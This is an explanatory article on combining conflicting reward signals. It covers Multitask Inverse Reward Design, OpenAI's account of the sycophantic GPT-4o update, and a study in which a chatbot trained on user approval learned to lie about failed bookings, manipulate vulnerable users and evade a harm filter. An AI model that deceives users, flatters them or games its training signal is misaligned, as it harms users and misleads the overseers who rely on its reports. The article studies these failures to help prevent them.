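*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts with a conflict between two channels. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always chooses cake. Perhaps she mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. A robot that learns from what she says confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake, so at least one of them has a wrong model of Alice.

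Multiplying the likelihoods can give a meaningless answer here. Suppose the robot considers three foods equally probable at first.

| What Alice prefers | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 67% |

The robot concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, even though neither channel supports that. All three products are tiny, a sign that something is wrong with the error models, but rescaling the products to add up to 1 hides this.

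Gaussian error models hide conflict in another way. They put the answer between the two readings, with a standard deviation that depends only on the assumed noise, not on how far apart the readings are. In the gamepad example, 100 readings from each channel give averages 4 centimetres apart, although chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 centimetres. The robot still calculates the same standard deviation as it would if the averages matched.

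Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to respond to such a conflict by considering a wider range of reward functions. They assume it can act, learn more later and avoid steps it can't undo. This leads them to four requirements for the combined distribution:

- **Any mixture of features.** One source may be right about the laptop and the other about the person, so the robot should consider every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
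- **Trade-offs in between.** Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. If she values an hour at $1, the $2 flight is best, and at $1.50, the $6 flight is. The robot should keep all four possibilities open and ask her.
- **Useful agreement.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, such as using soap to wash dishes, most of the reward functions should lead to it too.
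- **Balance.** Each source's preferred behaviour should come up about equally often, even if one source happens to use larger numbers.

The first and third requirements are in tension, because the more a robot relies on what its two sources agree on, the less it can protect itself against both being wrong.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes the two conflicting reward functions as input and mixes the behaviour they lead to:

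1. It draws a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories, a fraction b from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. It finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.
4. It repeats these steps many times and keeps all the resulting reward functions.

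In the tests, the researchers drew b from a distribution that favours the extremes, with about 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. So most of the reward functions stay fairly close to one source, while others lead to behaviour in between.

They prove that acting on any of these reward functions earns at least as much true reward, on average, as acting on the worse of the two sources. If following Alice's words would earn 8 and following her choices would earn 3, the robot earns at least 3. This rules out results like the pasta, but the guarantee is modest, since a robot that picked a source by flipping a coin would meet it too.

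A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every mixture of the two sources' feature weights. The table compares both versions with two simpler methods.

| Method | Any mixture of features | Trade-offs in between | Useful agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two reward functions | No | No | Partly | No |
| Multiplying Gaussian likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
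| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The researchers tested seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo these steps. It avoids actions that would stop it from satisfying a reward function it still considers possible.

In one test, the first source valued cake at 3 and pasta at 1, and the second valued toast at 3 and pasta at 1. MIRD made dough, which can be used for cake or toast but not pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour so that it could still make pasta, which would be the best choice if the first source were wrong about cake and the second about toast. Which behaviour is better depends on how much we trust the sources.

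In another test, both sources favoured cake, one of them only weakly. Every method made a cake except the Gaussian one, which calculated a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake and so did not make one.

In the last test, one source gave toast a value of 1 and the other gave cake a value between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot should make dough and then stop, since the sources disagree about the next step. Adding the reward functions always produced toast. The two versions of MIRD were the least likely to favor the source with the larger value, but with them the robot sometimes did nothing. This happens because the third step of the algorithm can assign dough a negative reward when the simulated agents don't want it, and the cautious robot then doesn't use the flour.

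These tests cover only half of the plan, because the robot had no chance to ask Alice what she wanted. MIRD also has to solve a complete reward-learning problem for every reward function it produces, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation in realistic settings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a biased feedback channel affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

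The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

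Adding a new signal can reverse which answer training favours, even if the weight on the old signal stays the same. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the click reward scores the flattering one 5 points higher. With a weight of 0.3 on clicks, the honest answer wins by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points, but a small increase in that weight to 0.5 makes it lose by 0.5.

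Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because users had responded well.

The trial with users measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it probably shared much of the new reward signal's bias. In terms of the correlation formula, the trial and the training data were far from independent, so the good result added little evidence. The testers' judgment was a separate channel, and it conflicted with that result.

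By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user trials look good.
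- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more, and some users may be able to try new versions early.
- OpenAI will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback.

OpenAI acknowledged that the relative weights of its reward signals shape the model's behaviour, but it didn't publish the weights it used before, during or after the faulty update. It also didn't report how much of the problem came from clicks rather than the other changes, or whether clicks remained part of the reward. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a smaller weight on clicks would have been safe. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

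### Models trained only on approval

In GPT-4o, clicks were one signal among several. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users' approval is the main reward. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users in all four settings and gave the ratings in three of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in the other.

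Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users who heard about the error gave poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. It also learned to support users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and to agree with political views, however extreme. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

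The researchers then made only a small share of users in therapy-like conversations easy to manipulate. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A single reliability estimate for the whole channel would miss this, since 98% of the users were giving sensible feedback. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed it too, as the chatbot scored no worse on them than before training.

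The researchers added a second channel, human preference data about safety, which accounted for up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but scores on safety tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. The experiments show what training can produce when feedback rewards harmful behaviour, but not how often real users give such feedback.

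### Four ways to handle a conflict

One option is to ask the person. Alice's assistant could show her the four flights before it books one. Asking is most useful when the answer comes through a channel without the suspected bias. If Alice mentioned toast to impress her friends, she will give the same answer when asked again in front of them. Questions also take people's time, and some people can't give a useful answer. The users who wanted a booking couldn't see that the tool had failed, so asking whether they were satisfied would have rewarded the lie.

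One option is to **widen the uncertainty**, as MIRD does when it replaces two confident reward functions with a range of them. The robot is then less likely to do something it can't undo, but it may leave the flour on the shelf while Alice waits for her lunch. If both sources make the same mistake, they don't conflict, so the robot doesn't become more cautious.

**One option is to give one channel a veto.** OpenAI adopted a form of this when it allowed concerns about behaviour to block a release. The channel with the veto needs to be reliable about the things it can block, because the others can no longer correct it. The trained model may also find a way around the veto. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harm. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk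 users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The researchers consider this harder to detect than the original lie.

If engineers know the direction of a channel's bias, they can **model the bias** and correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from making sycophancy more common than it was in the starting model. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty is the whole reward gap of 0.2. To apply it, the software has to recognise when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Otherwise, it would also penalise the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. The correction doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting model already had.

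Even a known bias can be hard to remove. Han and colleagues noticed that their model of heart reactions penalised justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Nie and colleagues stripped every emoji from the answers before their reward model scored them, so that it couldn't favour emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.
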